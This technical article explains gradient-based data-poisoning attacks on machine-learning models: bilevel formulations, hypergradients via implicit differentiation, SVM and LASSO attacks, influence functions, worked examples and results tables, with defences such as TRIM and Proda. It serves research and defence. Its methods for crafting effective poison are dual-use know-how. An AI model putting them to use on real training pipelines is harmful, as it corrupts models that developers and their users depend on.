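# Bilevel and gradient-based optimisation of data poisoning: precision, computational cost and suboptimal convergence

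## Poisoning as two nested optimisation problems

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters some of the training examples, the developer trains the model as usual, and the finished model makes mistakes that suit the attacker. Attackers can do this because developers collect much of their data from anonymous and unverified sources on the web, a practice that Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues describe in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020).

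An attacker can make poisoned examples by hand, for instance by labelling pictures of stop signs as speed limits, or can compute them. To compute them, the attacker treats the trained model as a function of its training data, expresses the damage as a number, and follows the gradient of that number back through training to the data. This creates two optimisation problems, one inside the other, a structure called bilevel optimisation. Heinrich von Stackelberg's economic model from the 1930s has the same structure, with a leader who moves first and a follower who then chooses their own best response. In poisoning, the attacker is the leader and the training procedure is the follower.

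### Training, loss and the attacker

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, written w. Each training example consists of an input and a label, the answer the model should give. The loss measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. Training means finding the w with the lowest loss on the training set, D_tr, often with a penalty on large parameters. Developers then evaluate the model on test data not used in training. An attacker rarely has the test data, so they measure the damage on a separate set of clean examples, the validation set D_val.

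*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse et al., 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts attacks by what the attacker wants, knows and can change. An indiscriminate attack lowers accuracy on test data in general, until the model is useless to its owner. A targeted attack changes the prediction on chosen test inputs and leaves the others alone, so ordinary users notice nothing. Backdoor attacks aim at particular inputs too, but the attacker must also add a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels, to the input at test time.

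In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the training data, the type of model and the training procedure. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers use the setting because it shows the worst that could happen. An attacker who knows less can train a surrogate model on similar data, optimise the poison against the surrogate, and hope that the poison also works on the victim's model. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term grey-box for attackers with partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture or some of its training data.

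The attacker's changes are limited partly by quantity. A poisoning point is a training example that the attacker adds or alters, and the poisoning budget, ε, is the number of poisoning points as a fraction of the clean training set. Adding 60 poisoning points to 1,000 clean examples therefore uses a budget of 6%. Some papers divide by the whole poisoned set instead, which gives 5.7% for the same attack. Cinà and colleagues count up to 10% of the training data as a small amount of poison and up to 30% as a medium amount. Each poisoning point is also limited individually. Pixel values must stay within a fixed range, and in a clean-label attack every poisoning point must still look correctly labelled to a person. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, combine both kinds of limit in a budget that sets the number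 of examples and the maximum distance each may move from its original.

### The bilevel problem

Write D_p for the set of poisoning points. An indiscriminate attack then takes this form:

maximise L(D_val, w*) over all permitted D_p,

where w* is the w that minimises ℒ(D_tr ∪ D_p, w).

Here ℒ is the training loss, including any penalty, and L is the loss on clean validation data, without any penalty. The inner problem is to find the parameters w* that minimise ℒ on the clean data and the poison together. The outer problem is to choose the poison that maximises L at w*. In a targeted attack the inner problem stays the same, but the outer problem becomes a minimisation. The attacker picks a test input and a wrong label, then looks for the poison that minimises the trained model's loss on that pair.

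Cinà and colleagues call the indiscriminate version hard because its two objectives conflict. Training lowers the loss on data from the same source as the data on which the attacker tries to raise it, and the clean examples in D_tr constantly counteract the poison. A second difficulty is that the w that minimises the training loss may not be unique. A simple model may have exactly one best w, but a neural network has many, and which one training reaches depends on the random initial parameters and the order of the examples. The attacker therefore optimises the poison against a different training run from the one the victim will carry out.

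A gradient gives the slope of the validation loss with respect to every feature of a poisoning point at once. Measuring those slopes by trial would mean changing each feature in turn, retraining the model and checking whether the loss had risen, which is impractical for all but the smallest problems. An image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so a single step of a single poisoning point would take 784 training runs.

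### The gradient through training

The validation loss is computed on clean examples using the trained parameters w*, so a poisoning point affects it only by changing w*. If w* is held fixed, the gradient of the loss with respect to the poisoning point is zero, however harmful the point is. To get a useful gradient, the attacker has to calculate how w* would change if the poisoning point changed slightly.

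For one poisoning point with input x, the chain rule of calculus splits the answer into parts. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, write it in this way, with A for the attacker's objective:

∇ₓA = ∇ₓL + (dw*/dx)ᵀ ∇_w L

The term ∇ₓL covers any direct effect of the poisoning point on the validation loss. It is usually zero, except in models that store training examples, as some support vector machines do. The factor ∇_w L, the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the parameters, is easy to compute. The difficult part is dw*/dx, the change in the trained parameters per unit of change in the poisoning point. Implicit differentiation uses the fact that the gradient of the training loss is zero at w*, and calculates how w* must change to keep it zero when x changes. Unrolling treats training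 as a sequence of small update steps and differentiates back through them. Either method gives the hypergradient, which is the gradient of the attacker's objective taken through training.

The attacker uses the hypergradient in a loop known as projected gradient ascent. In each iteration, the attacker trains the model with the current poison, computes the hypergradient, moves the poisoning point a short way along it, and brings the point back if it has left the permitted range. The attacker repeats these steps until the objective stops rising. Following earlier work, Muñoz-González and colleagues simplify the attack by moving one poisoning point at a time and keeping its initial label fixed.

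### A worked example

In a minimal example, the model is a line through the origin, y = wx, with the slope w as its only parameter, and training minimises half the sum of squared errors. The two clean training points, (1, 1) and (2, 2), lie on the line y = x, so clean training gives w = 1. The attacker adds one poisoning point (x, −1), whose label is fixed, and chooses x between −3 and 3. The validation set is the single point (1, 1).

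For a line through the origin, the best slope is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x². With the poison included this is

w(x) = (1 + 4 − x) / (1 + 4 + x²) = (5 − x) / (5 + x²).

The validation loss is ½(w − 1)². Substituting w(x) gives the attacker's objective as a function of the poison alone:

½ [(x + x²) / (5 + x²)]².

Differentiating the formula for w(x) gives the missing term, dw/dx = (x² − 10x − 5) / (5 + x²)². The hypergradient is (w − 1) · dw/dx. At x = 1, w is 2/3 and dw/dx is about −0.389, so the hypergradient is (−1/3)(−0.389), or about 0.130. Because it is positive, the attacker increases x.

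The objective is zero at two places. At x = 0 the poisoning point is (0, −1), and every line through the origin misses it by the same amount, so it has no influence on the slope. At x = −1 the point is (−1, −1), which lies on y = x, the line that fits the clean data, so the slope does not change. These two minima divide the permitted range into three intervals, and ascent in small steps cannot cross from one interval to another.

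| Starting position | Where ascent ends | Trained slope w | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| x above 0 | x = 3 | 0.143 | 0.367 |
| x below −1 | x = −3 | 0.571 | 0.092 |
| x between −1 and 0 | x ≈ −0.477 | 1.048 | 0.001 |

If x starts positive, the hypergradient stays positive until x reaches the boundary at 3, where the poison reduces the slope from 1 to 1/7. If x starts below −1, the hypergradient is negative and x moves to the other boundary, where the poison has a quarter of the effect. Between −1 and 0, the poison instead makes the line slightly too steep. Its effect in this interval is greatest at x = 5 − √30, about −0.477, where dw/dx is zero. Ascent stops there with almost no damage done, and the local gradient gives no indication that the attack at x = 3 is more than 300 times as strong.

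For every x, the training loss is a parabola in w with a single lowest point, which training finds exactly. The attacker's problem still has three local optima, solutions that no small change improves, and only one of them is the best attack. A convex inner problem therefore does not guarantee a convex outer one.

### Why an attack may fall short

When an optimised attack does little harm, the cause may be a local optimum, an inaccurate hypergradient, or a goal that no poison within the budget can achieve. Each cause needs a different remedy, and the final accuracy of the victim's model does not show which one is responsible.

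The table shows local optima. The usual remedy is to restart from a different point, which works well in the example because a random start lands in the best stretch half the time. With dozens of poisoning points and hundreds of pixels in each, nobody can draw the curve, and a handful of restarts samples very little of it. The difficulty persists for models in everyday use. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, study a standard two-class model with a penalty that guarantees exactly one best w. The attacker's problem is still nonconvex, because the features of the poison and the parameters of the model are multiplied together in the condition that links them. Costa and co-authors rewrote the problem so that these products are the only nonconvex part, then used SCIP, a solver that searches for provably global solutions.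 On eight datasets, the reformulation gave much tighter limits on how good any attack could be, but proving a particular attack optimal remained difficult.

An inaccurate hypergradient moves the search in the wrong direction or by the wrong amount. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (Liao, Dangel and Yu, 2026) describes where the errors come from. Unrolling only the last few steps of training ignores the influence of earlier steps. Implicit differentiation needs the inverse of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss), which people approximate crudely for large models. It also assumes that training has reached a minimum, which is seldom true for neural networks.

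In the straight-line example, suppose the attacker saves time by running a single training step from w = 0 with a step size of 0.1. This gives w = 0.1(5 − x), so the attacker takes dw/dx to be −0.1 everywhere. At x = −2 the true hypergradient is −0.052, but the one-step estimate is +0.03, which has the wrong sign. The one-step estimate is positive over the whole range, so following it leads to x = 3, the best attack, from every starting point, whereas following the exact hypergradient from x = −2 leads to the weaker attack at x = −3. The error helps here only by luck, but the example shows that a more precise gradient does not always yield a stronger attack.

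Some goals are unreachable with a given number of poisoning points, however good the optimiser. Suppose the attacker in the example wants a negative prediction at the validation point, which requires a negative slope. With one poisoning point, the slope w(x) stays between 0.143 and 1.048 as x runs from −3 to 3. Two poisoning points at x = 3 are enough, because they make the slope (5 − 6)/(5 + 18), or about −0.04. Suya and colleagues generalised this kind of reasoning in 2021 by deriving, as Costa and colleagues summarise it, a lower bound on the number of poisoning points that an attacker needs to reach a given target model.

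Telling whether an attack failed because the search was weak or because the goal was impossible requires knowing the best possible attack, or at least an upper bound on the damage it can do. Sosnin and colleagues compute both for small linear models by encoding the choice of poison, every training step and the final evaluation as one large optimisation problem with integer and continuous variables. Any solution the solver finds is a working attack, and the solver's bound limits the damage that any attack within the budget can do. If an attack's damage equals the bound, the attack is provably optimal. This guarantee covers only one fixed set of initial parameters and one fixed order of the data, and it takes a lot of computation. On Halfmoons, an artificial dataset with 100 training points in two dimensions, the solver proved optimality within an hour only when the attacker could flip fewer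 than six labels. For larger budgets, a gap remained between the best attack found and the bound, and failure to reach a goal within that gap could mean either that the search was weak or that the goal was impossible. For neural networks of practical size, there is no exact answer to compare with.

### Flipped labels as the baseline

Researchers can always compare an optimised attack with poison made without optimisation. The simplest kind is label flipping, in which the attacker gives a real example a wrong label and adds it to the training set. This requires no gradient and no knowledge of the model. Goldblum and colleagues note that methods which avoid the bilevel problem can be seen as heuristics for solving it. On that view, label flipping is a guess at the solution that takes very little computation.

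In the example, flipping the label on a copy of (1, 1) gives the poisoning point (1, −1) and a loss of 0.056. Gradient ascent from there raises the loss to 0.367, but ascent from x = −0.3 ends at 0.001, which is worse for the attacker than the label flip alone. If the attacker may also use other labels, a flipped copy of (2, 2), the point (2, −2), gives a loss of 0.395, higher than any in the table. The search could not reach this point because it kept the label at −1.

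The strength of a label-flipping baseline depends on which labels the attacker flips. Cinà and colleagues report a finding by Xiao and co-authors that random flips can be far from the best ones, and that choosing the best set is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Beating random flips is therefore a modest test. On MNIST, the optimised points of Muñoz-González and colleagues did much more damage to a linear classifier than the same number of random flips. Bilevel attacks have compared less well with carefully designed heuristics. In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) attacked linear classifiers with a rule that never retrains the model, and it matched or outdid the bilevel attacks in a fraction of the computing time.

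## The 2012 attack on support vector machines

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) computed gradients through the training process to attack a standard two-class classifier. One poisoning point among 100 clean examples raised the classifier's error on handwritten digits from 2–5% to 15–20%. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, which later gave it the Test of Time award, as Analytics India Magazine reported.

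The attack is white-box, and the attacker chooses the labels of the added examples. A later chapter on the same attack, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), adds that such attacks are possible against classifiers that operators repeatedly retrain on data collected during use.

### How the boundary responds to one point

A support vector machine (SVM) sorts inputs into two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, by the sign of a score, f(x) = w·x + b. The aim of training is a boundary with a wide margin, a strip on either side that contains as few training points as possible. A point's hinge loss is 0 if y·f(x) is at least 1, which means the point is on the correct side and outside the strip, and 1 − y·f(x) otherwise. Training minimises ½‖w‖² plus C times the total hinge loss, where the constant C sets the weight given to errors relative to margin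 width.

The trained w is a weighted sum of the training inputs, w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, with each weight αᵢ between 0 and C. Correctly classified points outside the strip have weight zero, so deleting one does not move the boundary. Points on the edge of the strip generally have weights between 0 and C, while points inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary have weight C. The points with non-zero weights are the support vectors.

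When the attacker moves a poisoning point by a tiny amount, the boundary shifts. As long as no training point changes group, the points on the edge of the strip stay there, so each still satisfies y·f(x) = 1. The condition Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0, which every trained SVM satisfies, also still holds. The unknowns are the changes in the edge points' weights and in b, and differentiating these conditions gives one linear equation for each unknown. The system has only one more equation than there are edge points, so it stays small even when each input has hundreds of features. Its solution gives the change in each validation example's score, and adding up the resulting changes in hinge loss gives the hypergradient.

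This hypergradient is proportional to the poisoning point's weight α. If the point moves out of the strip on the side that matches its label, α and the hypergradient both fall to zero and the search stops.

The method also works on SVMs with curved boundaries. These use a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs as if they were in a transformed space. The poisoning point enters the calculation only through the kernel, so the attacker can differentiate the kernel to find which way to move the point in the original input space. Earlier attacks on such models found points only in the transformed space, and attackers had no practical way to turn those points into real data.

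### The ascent loop

The attacker copies a real example, flips its label, for instance from 7 to 1, and then runs projected gradient ascent with steps of a fixed length. With a linear kernel, the validation loss can rise without limit as the point moves away from the data, so Biggio and colleagues confined the point to a box.

The attack updates the previous SVM solution incrementally after every step, because retraining from scratch would be slow. It also keeps each step very small, because the hypergradient is valid only while no training point changes group, and it is hard to tell how far the poisoning point can move before one does. Optimisers often try several step lengths and keep the best, but here each long step would need a slow update of the SVM. The search is therefore slow and takes many tiny steps, and the paper lists a better choice of step as future work.

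The starting point matters because an example copied from too near the boundary may soon stop being a support vector. Its weight then falls to zero, which leaves the attacker with no gradient to follow. Biggio and colleagues therefore recommend starting well inside the region where the chosen label is wrong. They leave open how to choose the best set of starting points for an attack with several poisoning points.

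"Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines" describes the validation loss as nonconvex and reports that gradient ascent "reliably identifies good local maxima". The direct evidence is an artificial two-dimensional problem with 25 training and 500 validation points per class. Retraining with a poisoning point at each position on a grid showed the whole error surface. With a linear kernel, the ascent ended in a corner of the box of allowed positions. With a curved boundary, it ended at a local maximum of the hinge loss that also had the highest classification error in the area. Digit images have too many pixels for such a map, so in the digit experiments a "good" maximum means one much better than the starting point.

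### Results on handwritten digits

The digit experiments used three pairs from MNIST: 7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0. For each pair, Biggio and colleagues drew 100 training examples and 500 validation examples at random, and tested on about 2,000 images per digit. They trained a linear SVM with C = 1. In the runs they show, a single poisoning point, equal to 1% of the training set, raised the error to 15–20%.

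Because every attack starts from a mislabelled copy, the error before the first step is the error from a single random label flip. Gradient ascent raised the error well above what the wrong label alone caused. During the ascent, the lower part of the 7 visibly straightened towards a 1, and the bottom of the 9 grew rounder, like an 8.

The runs shown are examples rather than averages. In another experiment, with several poisoning points and repeated random samples, error grew steadily with the amount of poison but varied a lot from run to run. Biggio and colleagues attribute the variation to the small samples. In a training set of 100, each example also has an unusually large effect on the boundary, so the same single point would probably do far less damage among thousands. The researchers added the poisoning points one at a time, and optimising them together might have done more damage.

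Their method also assumes that the attacker controls the label. If a spam filter learns from its users' reports, an attacker can send any message but cannot guarantee how users will label it. The attacker also needs a real email whose features match the optimised point, which may not exist.

### The general formula

The SVM derivation relies on conditions that hold before and after the poisoning point moves. For any model with a smooth training loss, an equivalent derivation needs only the condition that the gradient of the training loss is zero at the trained parameters w*.

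∇_w 𝓛(x, w*) = 0

When x changes, retraining moves w* so that the gradient is zero again. Differentiating the condition with respect to x gives

∇ₓ∇_w 𝓛 + (dw*/dx)ᵀ ∇²_w 𝓛 = 0.

The first term is the direct effect of x on the training gradient, and the second is the effect of the shift in w*. The two must cancel. If the Hessian ∇²_w 𝓛 has an inverse, the equation can be solved for dw*/dx, the term missing from the chain rule. Substituting it there gives the formula in the general form that Muñoz-González and colleagues use:

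∇A = ∇ₓL − (∇ₓ∇_w 𝓛)(∇²_w 𝓛)⁻¹ ∇_w L.

This is implicit differentiation. It uses only the end point of training, so the path by which training arrived there does not matter.

The straight-line example provides a check. Its training loss, with the poisoning point (x, −1) included, is ½[(w − 1)² + (2w − 2)² + (wx + 1)²]. The derivative with respect to w is w(5 + x²) − 5 + x. Differentiating again with respect to w gives the Hessian, 5 + x², and differentiating with respect to x gives the mixed term, 2wx + 1. At x = 1, where w = 2/3, these are 6 and 7/3, so dw/dx is −(7/3)/6, or −0.389. The validation gradient ∇_w L is w − 1 = −1/3, and ∇ₓL is zero. The formula then gives

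∇A = 0 − (7/3)(1/6)(−1/3) = 7/54 ≈ 0.130,

which matches the result from differentiating w(x) directly.

### The cost of the Hessian

The Hessian of a model with p parameters has p² entries and takes O(p³) time to invert. A linear classifier of MNIST images has 785 parameters, so its Hessian takes up about 2.5 megabytes at four bytes an entry. Muñoz-González and colleagues later used another method to attack a digit-recognition network with more than 450,000 parameters. A Hessian for 450,000 parameters would take up about 810 gigabytes, and the attacker would have to recompute it after every update to the poisoning data.

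The attacker can avoid forming the matrix, because the formula uses the inverse only in a product with the vector ∇_w L. It is enough to find the vector v that solves

(∇²_w 𝓛) v = ∇_w L,

and then compute ∇A = ∇ₓL − (∇ₓ∇_w 𝓛) v. One such system serves all the features of the poisoning point. In the straight-line example, v is (−1/3)/6 = −1/18, and multiplying by −7/3 again gives 7/54.

Conjugate gradients is a standard method for solving such a system by successive improvements to v. Each iteration needs the Hessian only in a product with some vector z, and two ordinary gradients are enough to approximate that product:

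(∇²_w 𝓛) z ≈ [∇_w 𝓛(w + hz) − ∇_w 𝓛(w)] / h, for a small number h.

The right-hand side measures how the training gradient changes when the parameters move slightly in the direction z. A vector of 450,000 entries takes 1.8 megabytes, so memory is no longer the obstacle. In exact arithmetic the method may need as many as p iterations, but far fewer often give a good approximation. Each iteration still uses the entire training set. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, reduced this computation with an estimator that samples one training example at a time. On a ten-digit classifier trained on 55,000 images, ten repeats of 5,000 samples gave accurate results.

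Training must still reach a minimum, but a computer only gets close to one. Suppose training in the straight-line example starts from w = 2 and stops early at 1.1 instead of continuing to 2/3. At x = 1 the mixed term is then 3.2 and ∇_w L is +0.1, so the formula gives −0.053 instead of 0.130. The attacker would move the poisoning point towards x = 0, where it has no effect. Muñoz-González and colleagues warn that loose stopping rules can make the hypergradient too imprecise, and they think training large networks to the required precision at every step takes too much computation.

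### Feature selection and chosen models

The first studies to extend the attack were limited to models whose inner problem is convex, for which precise training is practical. In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (2015), Xiao, Biggio and colleagues attacked the linear methods ridge regression, LASSO and the elastic net. LASSO penalises the absolute size of each weight, which sets many weights to exactly zero and so selects a small set of features. The penalty has no derivative at zero, so an attacker might have to explore many possible directions there. Xiao and colleagues noticed that the optimality condition determines a single value for the missing derivative, so the attacker has only one direction to follow.

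Xiao and colleagues also improved the search. Their algorithm could revise every poisoning point on each pass through the set, used a line search to choose the step length, and projected any point that left the permitted range back into it. They tested the attack on a detector of malicious PDF files that used the counts of 114 keywords as features and had 300 training files. Adding 75 poisoning points raised LASSO's error from 2% to 20%, far more than random label flips did. Those points equal 25% of the original training set, or 20% of the poisoned set, which is the figure they report. Attacks computed on a separate sample of similar files worked about as well as those computed on the real training set.

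Poisoning less than 5% of the training data was enough to make LASSO's choice of features almost random compared with its choice on clean data. Ridge regression was somewhat more robust, perhaps because it spreads its weights over more features, so each training point has less effect on the selection.

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, gave the attacker a more exact goal. Machine teaching is the study of how to design training data that leads a learner to a chosen model. Their attacker picks target parameters and minimises the distance between them and the trained parameters, plus a penalty on the size of the changes to the data. The attacker may alter every training example, so the attack is limited by this penalty rather than by the number of poisoning points.

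In one experiment, the attacker wanted an SVM's ratings of wine to depend almost entirely on alcohol content. On 1,600 wines, the optimised attack achieved this with changes of size 370, against 515 for a heuristic that moved each example separately. In another, the attacker wanted a spam filter to ignore the word "credit". The optimised changes to 4,601 emails had size 232, against 390 for deleting the word's count from every email. Both baselines also achieved the goal, so the advantage of using the gradient was that it changed the data less. Mei and Zhu report a proof that their SVM problem is convex. An attacker's problem can therefore be free of inferior local optima if the goal and the permitted changes have the right form.

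For ordinary linear regression, they found the best attack without a search. The data were the number of days each year that a lake in Wisconsin was frozen, from 1900 to 2000, and the attacker wanted to hide the downward trend. The best attack changed every year's figure slightly when the penalty was the sum of squared changes, but changed only one year's figure, by a large amount, when the penalty was the sum of absolute changes.

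### Frozen deep features

Koh and Liang arrived at the same formula from statistics. An influence function estimates how the trained parameters change when one training example z receives slightly more weight:

influence of z on w* = −H⁻¹ ∇_w ℓ(z, w*),

where ℓ is the loss on that example and H is the Hessian of the average training loss. Removing one of n examples corresponds to reducing its weight by 1/n, so the estimate predicts the effect of a deletion without retraining. If the input changes instead of the weight, the same reasoning leads to the hypergradient. Koh and Liang describe their attack as mathematically equivalent to the one from 2012.

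They applied it to Inception v3, a large image-recognition network, after freezing all but its last layer. Training only that layer amounts to logistic regression on the features from the frozen layers, which keeps the inner problem convex. The attacker still differentiates through the whole network to learn which pixels to change. The model was trained to tell dogs from fish, using 900 images of each. It classified 591 of 600 test images correctly.

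For each of the 591 targets, Koh and Liang tried to reverse the prediction by altering training images so slightly that their stored 8-bit values stayed the same. They ran 100 steps per target and retrained the last layer after each step. Altering one of the 1,800 training images reversed the prediction for 57% of the targets, altering two did so for 77%, and altering ten did so for all but one. These are targeted, clean-label attacks that alter between 0.06% and 0.6% of the training images.

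Such tiny alterations worked because the frozen layers amplified them. In pixels, the images moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class, but in the network's features they moved by about as much as the average distance there. The result also depends on the victim using the same features that the attacker differentiated. Each target had its own poisoned training set, although one altered image reversed the predictions for 16 of 30 pictures of the same dog when the attacker optimised for all 30 together.

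### Influence estimates in deep networks

When the victim trains every layer of a neural network, the inner problem is no longer convex and the Hessian may have no inverse. The usual fix is damping, which adds a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal. Koh and Liang tried this on a network of 2,616 parameters that had not fully converged. For the 100 most influential training examples, the predicted effect of removing each one correlated at 0.86 with the actual effect of retraining without it.

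Later tests were less encouraging. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) used networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, so errors in solving the linear system could not explain a failure. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and estimates also worsened with depth.

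Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced most of the mismatch to three causes: retraining from scratch can end in a different minimum, damping holds the estimate close to the current parameters, and training usually stops before it converges. They proposed comparing the estimates with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which describes how the model would change if an example were removed while the model's parameters and its predictions on other examples stayed close to their current values. On MNIST, the correlations with the estimated change in test loss were as follows.

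| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity, the PBRF, and suggest that it can also be used for poisoning. That seems doubtful when the victim trains a whole network from scratch, because the attacker then needs to predict the effect of retraining, shown in the first column. Even there, the retraining started from the same initial parameters as the original run, which a real attacker would rarely know. However, the correlations come from removing 20 random examples, most of which may have had little effect to predict. Poison optimised for a large effect could be easier to predict, so the table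 is weaker evidence against attacks than against the estimates themselves.

The problem remained open in 2026. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) still describes approximations to the inverse Hessian as computationally demanding at scale, and *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (2026) reports no consensus on how to interpret influence functions in neural networks. According to *Distill on a Diet* (2026), several faster estimators have not closed the gap between estimated and true influence. It credits a recent method by Ye and colleagues with closing it by using models at flat minima of the validation loss, where a rough diagonal approximation can replace the full Hessian.

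## Linear models attacked by several solvers and by a simple heuristic

A computer can find the trained parameters of most linear models almost exactly, so an attack on such a model need not use an inaccurate hypergradient. This makes the outer search easier to judge. If two searches for the same poison end with different amounts of damage, the weaker one fell short of the best attack by at least the difference.

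### Moving the labels as well as the inputs

In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues attacked linear regression, which predicts a number such as a house price or a drug dose. Earlier attacks on classifiers chose each poisoning point's label at the start and kept it fixed, because the label had to be one of a few classes. A regression label is a number, so an attacker can adjust it by following a gradient. Jagielski and colleagues optimised the input x and label y of each poisoning point together, using implicit differentiation for both.

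Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, set out the hypergradient calculation. With d features, it requires solving a linear system with d + 1 rows, one for each weight and one for the constant term. Their house-price data have 275 features, so the matrix is 276 × 276, and a laptop can solve the system in a fraction of a second. For a poisoning point (x, y), the mixed term in the hypergradient is wxᵀ + (f(x) − y)I for the input and −x for the label, where I is the identity matrix.

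In the straight-line example, the input's mixed term is still wx + (wx + 1), or 2wx + 1. The Hessian is still 5 + x², so raising the label by one unit changes the slope by x/(5 + x²). The attacker may now choose any label between −2 and 2. At the point (−2, −1), the hypergradient is −0.052 for the input and +0.049 for the label. Ascent from there moves the input down to −3 and the label up to 2, where the validation loss is 0.574, the highest for any permitted point. With the label fixed at −1, ascent from the same start led to a loss of only 0.092.

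Optimising the label as well removes one inferior local optimum but leaves another. Ascent from (−0.3, −1) ends at the remaining one, near (−0.854, −2), with a loss of 0.015.

### Measuring damage on the poison itself

Wen and co-authors reran the 2018 attack under the name Opt and compared it with their own attack, Nopt. Both adjust one poisoning point at a time, choose the step length by a line search, and retrain on all the data after each move. Opt measures the damage on clean data only, whereas Nopt measures it on the clean data and the poison together. With n clean points and N points in all, the objective of Nopt is

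E = | L(clean and poison) / L(clean) − N/n |,

where L is the sum of squared errors. Poison drawn from the same source as the clean data would raise the total loss in proportion to the number of points, which makes E zero.

Wen and colleagues tested the attacks on data about house prices, loan interest rates, warfarin doses and bicycle rentals. They set the poison budget at 25% of the clean data, so poison could make up 20% of the poisoned training set. The mean squared errors for LASSO were as follows.

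| Dataset | No poison | Opt | Nopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.030 | 0.085 | 0.10 |
| Loans | 0.038 | 0.062 | 0.094 |
| Warfarin doses | 0.036 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Bicycle rentals | 0.015 | 0.049 | 0.15 |

The figures without poison come from tests of a defence that used fewer features, so they are only a rough reference. Across four kinds of regression and four datasets, Nopt reached a higher error than Opt every time. The difference ranged from 8% higher, for ridge regression on warfarin doses, to about four times as high on bicycle rentals.

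Some of this lead may have little to do with harm to users, because the loss on the whole training set includes the model's errors on the poisoning points, which nobody needs it to predict. In the straight-line example, a poisoning point at (0, −2) adds 2 to the training loss without changing the slope. An attacker who maximises the total loss on all three training points ends at (2.5, −2), where the slope is 0 and the validation loss is 0.5, compared with 0.574 for the best attack on the validation point. Since Wen and co-authors describe Nopt as raising the error on the training set, the table is weak evidence that it does more damage to predictions on clean data. It is even weaker evidence that the search improved, because the two attacks have different goals.

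Points that lie far from the fitted line are also easier to remove. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) included a defence called TRIM, which looks for the subset of training points that a linear model fits with the least error and trains on that subset. According to the study, TRIM kept the error within 1% of the unpoisoned model's for every attack, model and dataset tested.

Wen and co-authors proposed Proda as an alternative to TRIM, which in the worst case might have to search an enormous number of subsets. Proda draws enough small random groups of points that at least one almost certainly contains no poison. It fits a line to each group, keeps the points nearest to that line, refits, and selects the result with the smallest error. If a fifth of the data is poison, 38 groups of six points reduce the chance of failure to one in 100,000, but groups of 50 would require about 807,000 draws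 for the same chance. After Proda was applied, Opt and Nopt produced almost identical errors on all four datasets, so Nopt's apparent advantage disappeared. Those errors measure how well the model fits the points that Proda kept, not how well it would predict new cases.

### The penalty method

A fairer test of the search gives several solvers the same objective. Mehra and Hamm (2019), in *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization*, did this for a ten-digit classifier and introduced a solver that avoids the inverse Hessian. Their method treats the model's parameters w as something the attacker can choose, and charges the attacker for choosing parameters that training would not produce. For an indiscriminate attack, the combined objective is

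L(D_val, w) − (γ/2) ‖∇_w ℒ‖².

The penalty is zero when the gradient of the training loss is zero, as it is at the end of training. The solver takes several steps on w, then one on the poison, and gradually increases the penalty's weight γ. Mehra and Hamm proved that if w is optimal for the current poison and γ, the gradient of this objective with respect to the poison has the same form as the exact hypergradient, evaluated at a slightly wrong w. Under suitable conditions, the error in w disappears as γ grows.

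The straight-line example shows how quickly this can happen. At x = 1, the training gradient is 6w − 4, and the best w for the combined objective is (24γ − 1)/(36γ − 1). With γ = 1, this gives w = 0.657 and a gradient of 0.132 for the poisoning point. With γ = 10, it gives 0.666 and 0.130, close to the true values of 0.667 and 0.130. The solver reaches these estimates without inverting the Hessian.

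Mehra and Hamm used 1,000 training images, 1,000 validation images and 8,000 test images from MNIST, and attacked a logistic regression model trained with a penalty on large weights. Each poisoning point started as a real image with a random wrong label, and the label stayed fixed. The model reached 87% accuracy when trained on clean data. The table shows test accuracy after an indiscriminate attack, so lower figures mean more damage.

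| Budget | Label flipping | Unrolling | Implicit differentiation | Penalty method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86.7% | 85% | 82.1% | 83.3% |
| 3% | 85.2% | 82% | 74.4% | 75.1% |
| 6% | 84.6% | 79% | 66.9% | 67.6% |

In a targeted version, the attacker wanted the model to classify eights as threes. At a budget of 4%, label flipping succeeded on 24% of the eights, unrolling on 35%, implicit differentiation on 60% and the penalty method on 61%.

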